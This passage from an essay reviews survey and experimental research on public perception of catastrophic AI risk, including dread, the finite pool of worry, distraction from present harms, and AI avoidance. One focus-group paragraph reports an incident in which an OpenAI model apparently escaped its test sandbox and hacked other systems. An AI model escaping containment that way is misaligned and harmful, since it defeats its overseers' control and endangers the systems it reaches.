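| destroys humanity | −19.8 / −76.0 | 42.3 / 30.7 | −43.4 / −80.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 / −24.2 | 57.2 / 43.9 | −45.8 / −50.8 |
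| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 / −46.7 | 39.3 / 23.3 | −42.8 / −78.3 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 / 61.1 | 67.1 / 64.7 | −50.6 / −66.7 |
| *Average of all 71 scenarios* | 12.7 / 25.2 | 34.7 / 19.3 | −19.7 / −4.0 |

The public tended to expect that humans would lose control of AI within a decade, but tended not to expect AI to destroy humanity. They also rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than AI supervising their private lives or deciding who gets hired and fired (58.0). If people dread extinction by AI, they should rate it near the top of such a list.

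Many participants probably gave extinction a lower risk rating because they didn't take the scenario seriously enough to answer it literally, rather than because they thought it unlikely. Across the 71 scenarios, likelihood and risk had hardly any connection (a correlation of 0.15, not significant). The end of humanity got an average value of −43.4, so a lot of people passed over the worst available answer. Participants also rated extinction as less useless than AI making valuable art (−29.4 against −37.6). Brauner and colleagues say that the method captures quick, heuristic reactions. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence against widespread dread.

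Experts put the likelihood of AI destroying humanity 56 points lower than the public did, but the risk only 12 points lower. About 25 experts rated each scenario, so the exact gaps are uncertain. It is also unclear why experts see less risk. They may know more, but Sjöberg found that experts judge risks much as the public does unless they are responsible for managing them, in which case they see far less danger. Researchers who build AI arguably have a similar stake in it.

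In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner and colleagues also used the scenarios to compare 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. The average risk rating was 18.4 among the Germans and 3.5 among the Chinese participants. The Chinese participants weighted risk and benefit nearly equally (−0.463 and 0.484), while the Germans weighted benefit about twice as heavily as risk (0.715 and −0.337).

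But the researchers recruited both groups through their own social networks, and the median German participant was 25. The German group's average risk rating was 16 points below the larger German sample's 34.7, slightly more than the 15-point gap between the two countries. So recruitment may affect the ratings as much as nationality does. Roughly a dozen ratings per scenario in each country are too few to show whether Chinese and German people feel differently about catastrophe.

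### One general worry or two factors?

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, on a scale from 0 to 4. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor explained about half of the variation, far more than any other. A general level of worry that affected all 16 answers would produce roughly this pattern. If every pair of questions correlated at exactly 0.48, one factor would explain $(1 + 15 \times 0.48)/16$, or 51%, of the variation.

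Some of this may come from how people fill in surveys. All 16 questions asked about a concern, so someone who tends to give high ratings would look worried about everything. But even if some people really are more worried about AI in general, that wouldn't contradict the dread and unknown factors, which describe differences between hazards rather than between people. Clearer Thinking didn't ask how uncontrollable, fatal or new each problem seemed, so its survey can't test the two factors.

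In the survey's ranking of concerns, misinformation came first, autonomous weapons sixth and ceding control to AI seventh. Superintelligence, defined in the survey as AI far beyond human ability and potentially harmful to humanity, came 13th. The differences in the middle of the list were too small to rank those concerns reliably, but the top three were clearly ahead of superintelligence. The average rating for superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned".

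The survey also included an experiment on whether more detail affects concern. A random half of participants saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence concluded with the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 problems was only 0.14 points higher with the long descriptions, a difference that chance could explain. An average over 16 topics could conceal a larger effect on superintelligence alone, so this result doesn't show that vivid detail never frightens people.

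Two other surveys asked more directly about the unknown. In one, Tanibe surveyed 1,000 people in Japan in December 2024 for *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026), a study of how the public perceives risks from the development and use of AI. People were asked about six possible consequences of AI's spread, including unemployment and weaker human relationships. They most often expected risks that nobody had foreseen (65.8%), which Tanibe links to the unknown factor. But people who knew more basic science were more likely to expect unforeseen risks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that such worries come from ignorance.

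*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, found that 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Many Americans evidently expect both, and expecting unintended outcomes does not necessarily mean fearing them.

Tanibe also asked participants to rate nine ways in which AI developers might use or lose personal data, scoring separately, on five-point scales, how likely each was and how bad it would be for society. They thought it most likely that developers would train AI on what users type into it (3.86), but also considered this the least bad (3.20). People could easily judge human extinction from AI the opposite way, as unlikely but terrible.

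Japanese respondents in Tanibe's survey viewed AI in general significantly more favorably than nuclear power. Of those surveyed, 46.0% thought that AI had more pluses than minuses, and 16.2% thought the reverse.

But the American surveys suggest that most people aren't thinking of catastrophe when asked only about "AI". In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% gave AI one of the top two risk ratings for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Clearer Thinking found a similar gap, with 55% highly concerned about society and 35% about their own lives. Extinction would kill the respondent too, so anyone thinking of it should have given the same answer to both questions. Optimism may explain some of the gap, because people often believe that bad things are more likely to happen to others. The Italian workers, for instance, thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than others of the same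 age and expertise.

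## Experiments on what changes the fear and what the fear displaces

Polls and ratings can't show what makes people more afraid of AI, or whether that fear reduces their other worries. Some critics of extinction warnings care mostly about the second question. Their argument relies on the psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that greater worry about one threat reduces worry about others. In an early experiment by Weber and two colleagues, Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. The second time, they worried more about the weather and less about the country's politics, although the political situation was the same.

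Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply the hypothesis to AI. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for leaders whose followers credit them with superhuman powers, and Agar and Vilaça extend the word to dangers. They think Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, has a charisma that climate change lacks, much as people care more about Siberian tigers than about endangered blind mole-rats. They accept that ChatGPT gave people some reason to worry more about superintelligence, but they think that films and other stories, which offer no new evidence, caused part of the increase. If the pool is finite, that part may reduce worry about climate change.

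Agar and Vilaça offer no data and don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, it is hard to say that people worry about it too much. They also infer more worry from more discussion, but the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that attention and worry can change independently.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and one fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. Climate protests and wildfires between the two surveys could have hidden some loss of worry. However, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues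 (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall.

Under a rival hypothesis, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalization, worry about one threat spills over into others. Worries about AI and climate change could easily be linked this way. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

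The evidence therefore supports a finite pool of attention better than a finite pool of worry. AI could push climate change out of the news without making people worry less about it. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) described climate change as a background issue in an election year, with AI among the issues taking its place, but more than half of Americans still considered climate change a very or moderately big problem.

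### Extinction headlines and present harms

A narrower version of the argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples by gender and ideology.

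Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text. The first group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, the second's covered its immediate harms, and the third's covered its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

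The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings, with adjusted P-values in brackets. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P-values to account for the significant results that so many tests would produce by chance.

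| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

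The headlines made existential risks seem about a quarter of a point more plausible on the five-point scale and, if anything, made immediate harms seem more plausible too. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not reappear in June. The unadjusted P-value for the June result was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. A true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans like those in the June sample.

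Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the potential impact of both about the same. The similar impact ratings are strange if participants took the end of humanity literally. The ratings also resemble those in the German survey, where many people did not give extinction the worst available rating.

Five headlines are also a poor substitute for months of news coverage. By February 2024 the control group had lived through a year of public warnings, so the experiments measured only the effect of a few more stories. They can't show whether that effect fades within a week or grows with repetition. Participants could also rate every harm as high as they liked, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction has less space for one about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the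 result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. If distraction comes from limited attention, it is more likely to appear there than in individual ratings.

The result is weaker evidence about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, which is closer to Agar and Vilaça's claim, but focused their article on the ratings of AI.

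### An hour of argument at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

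Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though a median can move a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

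| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which would be expected if the arguments were new to them, but they may also have deferred more to a confident speaker. The drop among experts came entirely from two people, so it is very weak evidence. Participants reported their prior familiarity only after the event, and an hour of argument could have changed how much they thought they had known.

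The audience was self-selected. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on nearly the same question, but without the assumption of unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker people had just heard. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers overstate the change.

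The event is decent evidence that interested people can revise their estimate of the risk within an hour. It is less useful for studying dread, because the survey had no questions about how people felt. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it started too high to rise much.

### Visible risks and real incidents

Whether people can observe a danger is part of the unknown factor. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that bears on this. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked at a mock post from the social network Weibo for 40 seconds. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or well-known science commentators. Participants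 rated their fear of AI and the credibility of the post, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after.

Zhang has released the data and design but no results. If being unobservable makes a hazard more frightening, the invisible risks should produce more fear, though the 2013 replication of the original hazard ratings gives some reason to doubt this. Over 300 people are on each side of the comparison between visible and invisible risks. Each of the 12 combinations of risk and source has only about 53 people, so modest differences between them could easily go undetected.

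Campaign research from the summer of 2026 suggests that a real incident can persuade people when a warning doesn't. The firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in the first round were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, participants instead heard how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked others. Most had not known about the incident, and many were horrified.

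The incident looks like a signal event, but Engagious was searching for effective messages, reports no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time. Participants also began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but this is weaker support for Agar and Vilaça's argument because the new script itself mentioned Hollywood.

In the first round, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious recommends proposals that include government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Similarly, more people in Quinnipiac's national poll wanted safety standards than were concerned about human survival. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of dread, even though the dread theory predicts such support.

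The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. If people do avoid thinking about death, some who rarely think about extinction could still dread it.

### How to isolate dread

People who want to slow AI down may dread it, or they may just think a catastrophe is likely. An experiment on nuclear power shows how researchers could separate the two. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of electricity sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Half saw the sources by name, and the rest saw only information about their risks. Both halves had the same statistics, including the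 number of deaths in each technology's worst accident (Dove, 2019, *Public dread of nuclear power limits its deployment*).

People who saw the names made nuclear power's share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who did not. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would. If both figures describe the same comparison, seeing the names cut nuclear power's share from about 16.5% to about 10%.

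Everyone had the same figures, so ignorance of the accident record can't explain the gap. But the 6.6 points measure the name's whole effect, and dread may be only part of that. The word "nuclear" also brings to mind waste, weapons and high costs, and some people may not have believed the statistics. The preferences people express in a survey also may not be what limits a technology in practice. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) attributed the industry's troubles to huge costs rather than public fear.

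An AI version of the experiment could describe a technology that would raise incomes by 10% over a decade but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Half the participants would read that it was advanced AI, and the other half would read "technology A". All participants would then say how much of the extra income they would give up to remove the danger. If the first group gave up an average of four of the ten percentage points and the second gave up three, the AI label would account for the one-point difference.

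The 1% figure is difficult to use for AI because estimates of catastrophe come from experts who disagree, whereas nuclear power has an accident record. People who read "advanced AI" would also bring their own opinion of the odds. Researchers would need to ask participants what probability they had in mind, or they could mistake disbelief in the 1% for a lack of dread. YouGov's question about extinction caused by "a technology" resembles this design, but it included no risk figures, so it can't separate dread from beliefs about the odds.

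### Do frightened people avoid AI?

Gigerenzer measured the harm from avoiding a dread risk by counting extra road deaths after September 11. For AI, the easiest form of avoidance to measure is refusing to use it. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) found that about half of American adults never use chatbots. But 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, the most common one, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026).

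Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that half of adults never use a chatbot, probably because the samples or the wording differ. Both surveys found that use was rising, and in Rainie and Anderson's poll it rose even though 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. Gallup figures cited by yegg (2026) in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* show a similar pattern among young people. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who never used it went from 21% to 19%.

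Worried people seem to use AI less. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), 13% of people who saw AI as a big risk to society used it frequently, compared with 26% of those who were optimistic about its effects. But frequent use was similarly rare among people who worried about job losses (11%) or disinformation (10%), so the difference isn't specific to catastrophe. Use may also shape opinion. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most non-users viewed the technology's impact negatively, while users, who were much more likely to have had a good experience with it, were overwhelmingly positive.

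In YouGov's first 2023 poll, which is now old, frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than less frequent users. This suggests that fear of extinction does not lead people to avoid AI.

People who refuse AI also mostly give reasons other than catastrophe. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting AI tools. The most common were the environment (25 mentions), the practices of AI companies (24) and general mistrust of the systems (13). Catastrophe was not a theme. These scientists may still fear one but not cite it as a reason, since giving up AI tools saves a little electricity but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe in any comparable way.
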